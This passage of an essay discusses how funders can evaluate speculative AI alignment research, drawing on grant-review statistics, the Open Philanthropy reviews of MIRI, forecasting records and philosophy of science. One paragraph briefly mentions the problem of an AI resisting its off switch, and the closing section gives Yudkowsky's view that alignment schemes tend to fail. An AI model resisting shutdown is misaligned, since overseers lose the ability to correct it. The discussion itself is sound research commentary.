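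If Polanyi was right, a funder who supports only what researchers can fully justify will reject much of the most original work. This may also explain why Open Philanthropy achieved so little by spending many hours writing out MIRI's case. Polanyi thought that people pass on tacit knowledge mainly by working together, as a master and an apprentice do, so a sceptic might have learned more from a few months of joint research.

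However, a mistaken hunch can be just as hard to put into words as a correct one. Polanyi's argument gives a funder a reason not to reject an intuition just because the researcher can't put it into words, but it doesn't give the funder a reason to believe the intuition.

People can also put more of their tacit knowledge into words than they first think. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but could not at first say how. Interviewers asked them about particular babies and identified a range of cues. Some of these cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which then became part of a training programme.

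Weaker chess players can see that a great player's idea is good once someone leads them through it. Similarly, if capable people spend a long time with a researcher and still see no merit in the researcher's idea, that is some evidence against it, though weaker evidence if they lack the relevant background.

### How well experts predict research results

Grant committees provide a large-scale test of how well experts judge research before it is done. Panels of scientists score applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which generally funds those with the best scores first. Among 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. This held after accounting for the applicants' fields, publications, experience and institutions, so the panels had noticed something beyond the applicants'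 credentials. The link was stronger for exceptional work, which is encouraging for anyone funding research with a small chance of a large success. The same difference in score was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%.

The scores were much less useful for choosing between good applications. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

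These results are compatible, because an average difference across thousands of grants can be of little use in predicting how any one of them will turn out. The data also cover only funded grants, so they cannot show what the rejected applicants would have achieved. A funder of alignment theory probably has a harder task than the NIH panels, which judged familiar kinds of research. Citations would also be a poor measure of whether the work made AI safer.

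AI researchers also struggle to predict the results of experiments in their own field. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked 25 experts on language models and related systems which idea in each pair had performed better. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair. Of the experts, 68% had published on the topic they were judging. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Even the best-performing expert on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues identified after seeing the results, averaged 60.0%.

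The test was small, with 22 correct verdicts out of 45 (48.9%). A group that was right 60% of the time in general would score that low or lower about one time in twelve. Nine minutes with a summary is also a poor substitute for months of thinking about a project. But the experts did not seem to share much of an intuition. Each agreed with the majority verdict 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would agree with the majority about 69% of the time.

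Wen and colleagues also built an AI system to make the same predictions. Its base model, GPT-4.1, performed at about chance before training. After training on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for searching the literature, the system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs and 64.4% of the 45 pairs the experts had judged. Training the model on its own written explanations instead did not improve it, perhaps because the explanations were poor. This fits the two conditions well, since there are regularities in which AI ideas work and a learner can pick them up from thousands of results.

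Newer models can do some of this without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five models the code and current score for a machine-learning task and asked how a proposed change would affect the score. The best model predicted the right direction for 82% of 269 changes, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in outcomes. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments could improve its rankings more than switching to another model or increasing its reasoning effort. There is no comparable record of past results for ten-year alignment programmes.

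### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

Some alignment researchers also have a record of public forecasts. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky were debating how abruptly AI would advance, and looked for a question on which their views would lead to different predictions. They chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians in which about 8% of contestants win gold.

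Christiano restated the forecasts early the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They concerned whether an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, according to a passage quoted on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Yudkowsky therefore thought a gold at least twice as likely as Christiano did, though he did not predict one. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests.

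In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind system had reached the gold-medal standard. An OpenAI model had achieved the same score, 35 out of 42. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth (Willison, 2025). The sixth problem is usually the hardest, so Christiano's 4% forecast held up better that year than the one about gold.

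If the stated limits are taken as the forecasts, the result favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 16% to 8%, or 2. Someone who had previously given even odds to the two views of AI progress should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about two thirds. If no AI had reached gold, the ratio would have favoured Christiano, but only by 92% to 84%, or about 1.1. Christiano had agreed beforehand that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for winning, which means the same as a ratio of 2.

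This is modest evidence that Yudkowsky had the better sense of how fast AI would advance in mathematics. The speed of progress matters for choosing research because a programme has to finish in time to be useful. Christiano had said that an AI winning gold might raise the probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But the forecast did not depend on whether logical uncertainty was a better research problem than learning from human approval, so we cannot tell from the result which of them had chosen better. If anything, faster progress weakens the case for slow theoretical research like MIRI's, even though Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had given an AI winning gold the higher probability.

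Christiano raised an early estimate of under 4% during the discussion after looking at actual Olympiad problems and the scores needed for medals, and explained the change in a note on the market's page. A funder can give a researcher the same chance to improve on a first impression.

Forecasts about the research itself would be more useful to a funder than forecasts about AI in general. A researcher could predict, for example, that a particular open problem will be solved within two years, or that a team outside the organisation will use the solution. Soares did something similar in 2016 when he wrote down his predictions of how reviewers would judge MIRI's papers.

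### Questions for the researcher

People often cannot explain their own judgements accurately, so asking a researcher "why do you believe this?" may produce reasons that had little to do with the choice. Klein and others who study expert intuition ask about particular occasions instead. A funder could ask:

- Which research directions have you chosen before, including those you gave up, and what happened to each? A list of successes has the same flaw as the stories of Faraday and Archimedes.
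- When you were wrong, how did you find out, and how long did it take? "It stopped feeling exciting" is a much weaker answer than "someone found a counterexample in March".
- Can you describe one occasion when you dropped a promising idea? What did you notice first? The nurses identified their cues by answering questions like this.
- Who has come to share your intuition after working through it with you, and did you choose them because they already thought as you do?
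- Which three of these ten problems would you work on? The funder should ask again six months later, since people often judge the same case differently the second time. If the answer has changed and the researcher has learned nothing new, the first ranking was probably mostly noise.
- What do you expect to find in the next year, with what probability, and what would someone who rejects your approach expect? If both would expect the same thing, the result will not help the funder decide between them.
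- Which nearby questions would you refuse to judge? Engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback on their mistakes, tend to turn down questions outside their competence.
- Suppose the programme has failed completely. What went wrong? Klein calls this exercise a premortem. Each member of the team spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they read them out in turn, starting with the leader. People can think of more criticisms when they are told that the failure is certain, and hearing the leader's doubts first may make it easier for everyone else to admit to their own.

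## Asking outside experts: the Open Philanthropy reviews of MIRI

Few funders can judge a researcher's answers to such questions alone, so most will want to consult other experts. Open Philanthropy did this at length in 2016, before deciding on its first grant to MIRI, and published much of what it learned. It built its review around five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. All five belonged to HRAD. Four dealt with uncertainty about mathematics and one with reflection.

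### How the review worked

Four AI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written pieces. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers, with one or two reading each piece. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and asked for confidentiality, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it, based on a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda and talking to its staff. The advisers and three Open Philanthropy staff members then met for a day to compare their impressions.

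Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, planned different questions for the two groups of reviewers and described them to MIRI beforehand in an email that Soares later published. The outsiders were to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to obtain, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Only the advisers were to say whether the papers advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more papers like them would reduce the risks from AI.

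This division was sensible because a logician can judge a proof without having an opinion about AI. A single score would also have hidden the difference between a weak result and a strong but irrelevant one.

### An impressive paper on a doubtful problem

That difference mattered most for the paper *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. HOL is a logic that mathematicians and engineers use in software for checking proofs. Suppose a program may replace itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version must then be able to check its successor, and so on. Gödel's results stop a program from doing this in the obvious way.

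Fallenstein and Kumar avoided the obstacle by letting the assumptions vary with the number of generations still to come. A version with n generations still to come assumes that n enormous infinite sets exist, each larger than the last, and its successor assumes only n − 1. They also wrote software that automatically proves the necessary theorems for any n the user chooses.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the outside review of this paper. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. They thought it was an important milestone, although nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research",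 mainly because they expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb and use formal logic only occasionally.

The reviewers were much less impressed by the other published papers. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. Soares said the proof took MIRI less than a week. The reviewers also disagreed about how new the work was. One listed nine earlier works on learning from delayed feedback, while the other knew of no previous paper on unbounded delays. The difficulty of a finished proof is one of the more objective things a funder can ask about, yet the two experts'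 estimates differed by roughly a factor of ten.

*Inductive Coherence* is about making the probabilities of mathematical statements respect logical relations. One outside reviewer saw no reason to focus on the properties MIRI had chosen. The reviewer also pointed out that the algorithm would be extraordinarily slow, and that anyone who stopped it early would probably not know how close its answer was to the final one. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. The existing ideal theories of prediction cannot be run on any computer, so an algorithm that is merely very slow counts as progress.

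Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the notable exception of the reflection paper. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

The experts generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for making AI safer, although some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund, but called this conclusion particularly tentative.

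Open Philanthropy asked its advisers whether the obstacle MIRI had in mind was real, and how much the paper would help if it was. A funder who cannot decide the first question can learn more from the answers to the second. One adviser doubted that reflection would be a problem for practical AI systems, but called the HOL paper a meaningful step forward if it was. MIRI could attribute that adviser's scepticism to a familiar disagreement about premises. The adviser who read the paper on delays thought uncertainty about mathematics was worth somebody's time, but that the paper's results hardly addressed it. MIRI could not as easily attribute that criticism to different premises.

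### Reasons for paying anything

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It would have recommended the larger grant if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible. It made a grant at all partly because it had doubts about the review. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and Open Philanthropy suspected that his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem.

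Most of the other reasons for the grant did not depend on the quality of the reviewed papers. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to bring more people into AI safety without drawing them away from better jobs, and it valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. It thought MIRI might improve, since some of its staff were starting on machine learning. MIRI had also helped to start or support other useful projects. On the other hand, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

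A reader who knew only the size of the grant could therefore easily misjudge what the experts thought. A funder that wants others to learn from its reviews should say how much of the money is for the research and how much is for everything else.

### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked MIRI to forecast them. Soares gave what he warned were rough probabilities that an outside reviewer would find each paper bad, "meh" or good.

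| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both outside reviewers saw little significance in it |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | The outside reviewer was impressed |

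Soares expected most reviewers not to understand the HOL paper, which left out the connection with AI, so he gave it only a 10% chance of a good review. Yet it was the clearest success of the four papers. The forecasts were more accurate in total than for individual papers. The first three papers had two outside reviewers each and the last had one, so the forecasts implied about 1.2 good reviews out of seven. The actual number was probably one or two, depending on the reviews of *Optimal Predictors*, which Open Philanthropy did not publish. Soares also expected no serious technical flaws, but this forecast was less accurate, because one reviewer found gaps in the proofs about delayed answers.

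Soares had shown that he understood fairly well how MIRI's work looked to outsiders. But MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If that was true, neither a bad review nor the success of the forecast was evidence about MIRI's progress, because a strong programme and a weak one would have received the same reviews.

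Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect this in comments written before the reviews and published by Soares. He thought that any technique simple enough to use in a real AI system would have a core about three paragraphs long, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would find it obvious. He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused and grasping at complicated results. In his view, the main benefit came from stating a problem clearly enough for others to see that it was open.

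For example, people used to joke that it might be dangerous to be the person holding an AI's off switch. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, then proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone pressed it. The proposal failed, but it gave researchers a definite problem to work on. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason for a funder not to reward difficulty for its own sake. It does not show that MIRI's simple results were valuable, since most simple results are simple because they have little substance.

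### The dispute over the papers

MIRI's main objection was that the reviewers had looked at the wrong things. In its response to the grant, MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable. But it pointed out that the two most criticised papers had led directly to logical induction, which it considered much more important. Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling alone, and valued them because their methods conflicted. He had counted them as one result, but different outsiders reviewed each paper.

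One adviser came close to seeing this. The adviser explained why *Inductive Coherence* was unlikely to help with safety, then wrote that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling it with another notion of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting and might lead to something more exciting. So a reviewer could notice the promising part without sharing MIRI's outlook, though knowing about the other notion helped.

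Open Philanthropy was also partly responsible for the selection. It asked for papers by newer staff, to learn what an additional researcher might contribute, and wanted to avoid work that Christiano had co-written. MIRI had offered a paper on how agents can learn to predict one another, which Soares gave at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet these criteria. Open Philanthropy also wanted to learn about the best work MIRI could do, and papers chosen to show what a new employee would produce are a poor sample of that.

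Critics on an online forum were not persuaded. One thought MIRI should have known that its technical quality was in doubt and should have sent whatever would look best to academics. Soares replied that MIRI had published only ten papers on its agendas in the period, so there was little to choose from. The critic also found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda. If even they remained unconvinced, the critic thought, the research was more likely to be poor or misdirected than misunderstood.

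Another reader, who planned to donate to MIRI, thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair because laying the foundations of a new field is much harder than filling in details in an old one. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers answered that they had examined the foundations too, and cited the complaint that nobody had explained why *Inductive Coherence* required those particular properties. The reply is convincing for that paper, because the reviewer had asked whether the definition suited the problem MIRI started from.

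Soares accepted some of the blame for the failure to communicate. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote down what MIRI seemed to be claiming, and the document revealed many misunderstandings. Soares concluded that Dewey should have been explaining MIRI's ideas back to MIRI much earlier. A funder can easily ask for such explanations, which somewhat reduce the risk of mistaking a misunderstanding for a disagreement.

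### One very positive review

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was close to the $1.5 million a year it had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy attributed the decision largely to two changes. It had made more grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement, and a machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction.

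The researcher was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding in machine learning, both by reputation and by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody who met these criteria to a similar extent and was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. It remained sceptical that the research was valuable, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but the review strengthened the case for a more modest claim, that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Open Philanthropy added that it would not normally make such a grant to a laboratory because of one review, and that MIRI's earlier contributions also influenced the decision.

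In late 2016, the forum critic bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. The critic lost, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI. The bet was a good test of who could predict Open Philanthropy's review, but a favourable review is only an opinion about the research.

Another reader objected that so much money should not depend on one anonymous reviewer, and asked Open Philanthropy for its reasoning. It replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or arguments. Anyone can therefore check most of the unfavourable reviews from 2016 for mistakes, but not the favourable one that did more to change the funding. Even an anonymous summary of the reviewer's reasons would have helped other donors.

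Other donors mattered because Open Philanthropy wanted to provide only about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase was conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. This kept MIRI from depending too much on one funder. But the other donors' support was not a fully independent second opinion on the research, because many of them had read Open Philanthropy's reviews, and donors who follow a funder's published opinion add little evidence to it. Near the end of its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI had received perhaps 35–60% of what it would have expected from earlier years. Soares worried that donors were treating Open Philanthropy's grant as a reason to give less, while the critic suspected that the unfavourable reviews were responsible. Nobody established the cause.

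Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. This time a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy saw the basic advantages and disadvantages much as it had before.

### How much a good review is worth

How much one enthusiastic review should count depends on how the funder found the reviewer. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder gives a programme a 10% chance of being valuable. Any given reviewer is impressed by valuable work 20% of the time and by worthless work 10% of the time, because reviewers make mistakes and sometimes admire clever mathematics that leads nowhere.

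If the funder chooses one reviewer in advance and that reviewer is impressed, the likelihood ratio is 20% to 10%, or 2. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and the probability from 10% to about 18%. If the reviewer is lukewarm, the ratio is 80% to 90%, or about 0.89, and the probability falls only to about 9%. A single lukewarm review is weak evidence in this example because even valuable work usually gets one.

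Now suppose the funder asks twelve independent reviewers and learns only that at least one was impressed. The probability of this is:

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93% if the work is valuable

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72% if it is worthless

The likelihood ratio is now only about 1.3, because even worthless work will usually impress someone in twelve attempts. The probability rises to about 13%.

A funder who has all twelve reviews should count how many reviewers were impressed, not just check whether anyone was. If exactly one was, the ratio is 2 × (0.8/0.9)¹¹, or about 0.55, and the probability falls to about 6%. Whether a single enthusiastic review raises or lowers the probability therefore depends on how many other people were asked for one. If nobody was impressed, the probability falls below 3%, so many lukewarm reviews can together be strong evidence even though each is weak evidence.

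Open Philanthropy's situation in 2017 was somewhere between these cases. It disclosed that it had previously failed to find a comparable enthusiast, which readers needed to know. But the eight outsiders in 2016 had read earlier papers, and only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed logical induction, so it would be wrong to count the new reviewer as one success in thirteen attempts at judging the same work. An outstanding researcher may also be harder to impress. If such a person admired 5% of valuable work and only 1% of worthless work, their praise would have a likelihood ratio of 5 and raise the probability that the work is valuable from 10% to about 36%. A funder who relies on such praise should have some evidence of how often the reviewer praises worthless work.

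The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are independent, which was not entirely true in 2016. One adviser cited and agreed with Christiano's published view on whether reflection was a real obstacle, though the adviser had also analysed the problem in detail. Another added to a review after learning from the other reviewers of a further reason to care about uncertainty in mathematics. Discussion can correct mistakes, as it did in that case. A funder can get independent verdicts and still benefit from discussion by collecting written reviews before the reviewers meet.

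### Whom to ask

Reviewers who share a programme's assumptions are more likely to understand it, but they may also be too easily convinced. Christiano was relatively optimistic, and his years of thinking about alignment may have helped him see value that others missed. But people who find a set of problems unpromising tend to stop thinking about them, so enthusiasts will be overrepresented among those who have thought about them longest.

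Dewey later treated the lack of support among AI researchers as evidence against HRAD, but admitted that the same reasoning had seemed to fail for MIRI's work on philosophical decision theory. Dewey believed that work was a very significant advance, based on the judgment of a few philosophers who had studied it seriously, yet few other philosophers had taken it up. Social barriers seemed the best explanation for this. They seemed a weaker explanation for HRAD, because the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised one of them, and people who dismiss work because it comes from outsiders usually do neither.

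A funder can put different questions to different reviewers. Specialists with no interest in alignment can check whether the proofs are correct and new. People who accept the programme's premises can judge whether the results would help if those premises were true. A negative review from them is particularly informative, because they have the least reason to give one. To test the premises, the funder needs people who reject them and can explain why. It should choose all the reviewers before seeing any verdicts, and report how many it asked.

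The researchers' predictions are also worth recording before the reviews arrive, because a bad review is easy to explain away afterwards. They are more useful if the researchers give two probabilities for each review, one assuming the work is valuable and one assuming it is not. If the two are equal, the funder cannot learn from the review whether the work is valuable, and the researchers should suggest a different test. Soares gave only one figure for each verdict, and the two sides understood the figures differently. Soares meant the 8% chance of a good review for *Asymptotic Convergence* as a warning that the paper was little evidence of MIRI's abilities. Open Philanthropy apparently took it as a warning about the outside reviewers, and gave considerable weight to its own advisers' verdicts on the same papers. If each side had written down what it would conclude from a bad review, they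 could have discovered this difference while there was still time to send another paper.

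## Criteria for telling promising theory from unproductive theory

The 2016 reviewers could check MIRI's proofs, but they had no agreed way to tell whether a correct proof meant that the research was making progress. Philosophers of science have studied this problem for decades, mostly by looking back at theories they already knew had succeeded or failed, and alignment researchers have added their own tests. An assessor can turn each proposed criterion into a question about a research programme. Every criterion would have misjudged some important theory, so it helps to know how each one fails.

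### New predictions and patches

One way to judge a theory is to ask whether the last change researchers made to deal with a problem also predicted anything else. This test comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970) describes a research programme as a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. Every programme makes such adjustments. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if its members only explain away failures afterwards.

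In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier explained an oddity in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it. This rescued Newton's theory, but it also predicted where the planet would be, and astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

Lakatos's question works less well for William Prout's 1815 suggestion that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Careful measurements put chlorine at about 35.5, and for most of the century Prout's supporters could offer little but excuses. Then, in the 1910s, physicists discovered that an element can have atoms of different weights. Chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

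Lakatos discussed this case and accepted that a degenerating programme can recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that the criterion is then no use as advice, because supporters can always ask for more time. Lakatos replied that researchers may reasonably stay with such a programme if they admit how badly it is doing, but that research foundations should refuse to fund it. Whenever MIRI's supporters retreat from a precise theory to deconfusion, a funder could ask them whether the weaker claim predicts anything new. If it doesn't, the retreat is ad hoc.

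### The speed of recent progress

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems overall, but may reasonably work on one that has solved fewer if it is now solving problems faster than its rivals. When John Dalton proposed his atomic theory in the early 1800s, the older theory of chemical affinities explained much more of chemistry. But Dalton's theory was quickly explaining the fixed proportions in which elements combine, so chemists had reason to develop it even though they did not yet have good reason to accept it.

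Laudan also counted conceptual problems, such as a contradiction within a theory or between two theories. This makes his test easier to apply to alignment than Lakatos's, since researchers can remove a contradiction long before they can predict an observation.

The test would have wrongly rejected neural networks, the basis of all the leading AI systems today. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could not perform some elementary tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on. Progress was slow for more than a decade, and an assessor who compared rates of progress in 1975 would have backed programs built from explicit rules.

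Fast recent progress can also make a young field look more promising than it is, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. Soares described MIRI's best results as low-hanging fruit on strange branches, which suggests that this was a real danger. A funder can reduce this risk by asking researchers to rank their open problems by difficulty and checking later which ones they solved.

### Dawid's arguments from string theory

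String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, and physicists hope it will unite gravity with the other forces. Nobody has found a way to test it. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, asked in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) why so many physicists trusted it anyway, and found three arguments that did not depend on experiments.

The "no alternatives" argument is that physicists have searched hard for another theory that would do the same job and found none, which suggests that few exist. Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger gave a mathematical version in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). A theory with few possible rivals is more likely to be right, and a search for rivals is more likely to find nothing, so a failed search is evidence for the theory.

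Failing to find rivals to a theory is stronger evidence for it when the search was thorough. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or nine. If it has none, it is right, and if it has nine, it has a 10% chance of being right, so its probability of being right is 55%. If a thorough search would miss all nine rivals half the time, finding none raises that probability to 70%. If a half-hearted search would miss all nine 95% of the time, finding none raises it only to about 56%.

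This argument led physicists to the right conclusion about the Higgs boson. They proposed the particle in 1964 and found no better account of how elementary particles get their mass. Most of them expected it to exist well before experimenters detected it in 2012. The same argument misled nineteenth-century physicists, who could not see how light waves could travel without a medium, the ether. MIRI's leaders used a version of it when they said they knew of no approach that would make HRAD unnecessary. Few people had looked for one by then, and Dewey thought Christiano's work might already be such an approach.

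Dawid's second argument depends on whether earlier theories of the same kind succeeded once people could test them. The theory behind the Higgs boson had already predicted other particles, including the top quark, which experimenters found in 1995. But assessors have to decide which earlier theories are of the same kind. After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity.

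One criterion is whether the theory explains anything it was not designed to explain. Physicists first developed string theory to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, then noticed that it contained a particle with the properties needed to carry gravity. Dawid's third argument is that such surprises are a sign that a theory is on the right track. Similarly, James Clerk Maxwell found that his equations for electricity and magnetism implied waves that travelled at the speed of light, and experiments later confirmed that light is such a wave. Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner, also seemed to solve several unrelated problems, including what dark matter is made of. But physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have found none of these partners, though many expected to.

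The cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk attacked this way of thinking in *Defend the Integrity of Physics* (2014), arguing that physicists should not relax the demand for tests just because a theory is elegant. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival to string theory, made a narrower objection in *The Dangers of Non-Empirical Confirmation*. He agreed that scientists use arguments like Dawid's all the time to decide what to work on, but didn't think the result should be called "confirmation". Bayesians say evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all, but most people take "confirmed" to mean established.

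Another physicist, Daniele Oriti, warned in *No Alternative to Proliferation* (2019) that the "no alternatives" argument can undermine itself. It is only as strong as the search for rival theories, and people who are convinced there are no rivals stop searching. Dawid does not think the arguments can replace experiments, and he thinks a failed search is weak evidence unless similar theories have a good record. A funder can accept most of this criticism and still use the arguments to decide what people should work on, which is the use Rovelli allowed.

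### Reasons to pursue a theory

More recent philosophers have asked what makes a theory worth pursuing, apart from its chance of being true. Will Fleisher's *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022) gives as examples that a theory may be easy to test, suggest new experiments, or come with a useful analogy. These features help an inquiry succeed, but they need not be evidence for the theory.

Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer propose that assessors also check whether the researchers have a plan for dealing with the theory's known difficulties. They applied this to the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers abandoned the idea after 1954, when Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. Šešelja and Straßer argue that the study was not rigorous enough to justify abandoning the idea, and that it was still worth pursuing. In the 1980s, Robin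 Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium responsible.

Even a good research plan can fail, so an assessor should ask what people would learn if it did, as well as whether there is a plan. In the 1920s, David Hilbert set out to prove, using only the simplest methods, that mathematics contains no contradictions. His programme had a clear goal and definite steps, but Gödel showed in 1931 that it could not succeed as Hilbert intended. It is hard to call the work a waste, though, since it led to Gödel's theorem.

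### An insight that people can grasp in advance

Ngo (2022), in *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, proposed a test for unfinished theories. Researchers who have made a major breakthrough should be able to explain the key insight so that listeners readily see that it would be important if true, even if they don't believe it. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration passes this test easily.

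Ngo's own best counterexample was the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Even after Turing had fully explained it, a sensible reader could have wondered whether it was interesting or just a complicated mess, especially before he used it to prove anything. Physicists likewise saw the quantisation of energy at first as a trick to make their equations work.

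The test can still show where a programme's difficulty lies. Part of the problem in ARC's agenda for getting an AI system to report what it knows was how to match the system's concepts with human ones. Ngo spent a long time trying to work out which part of the agenda was supposed to solve this, then asked Christiano, whose main answer was that it might turn out to be easy. Ngo was very sceptical, but the answer revealed an important premise of the research.

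Shimi objected that many discoveries depended on ideas that looked wrong and scientists later discarded. Galileo, for example, had to change what people meant by rest and motion before his claims about a moving Earth made sense. An assessor who demanded a compelling insight at the start might have rejected useful mistakes like these. Ngo accepted the point and suggested that researchers should at least say whether they think they have an insight that could solve alignment, or have made little headway but know of no better direction, two claims that justify very different amounts of funding.

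Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced AI since the 1980s, questioned whether alignment needs a major insight, since engineers reached space by improving and combining many components. Ngo had allowed that alignment might not need one, and the test is much less useful if Drexler is right.

### The dispute about advance predictions

Ngo had raised a related question in a long written debate with Yudkowsky in the autumn of 2021. Yudkowsky's pessimism rested partly on a theory about minds. He argued that any system that is very good at achieving difficult goals must in some sense be doing the same kind of work, and that the mathematics of expected utility describes part of that work. Ngo thought a theory this deep should have made striking predictions in advance, as the great theories of physics and biology had, and asked what Yudkowsky's theory had predicted.

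Yudkowsky compared judging alignment schemes to judging a perpetual motion machine. Someone who understands the conservation of energy can reject the design without finding out which wheel will stick, and adding more wheels does not help. Similarly, someone who understands why capable systems pursue goals effectively should expect clever alignment schemes to fail, even before finding the flaw in each one.

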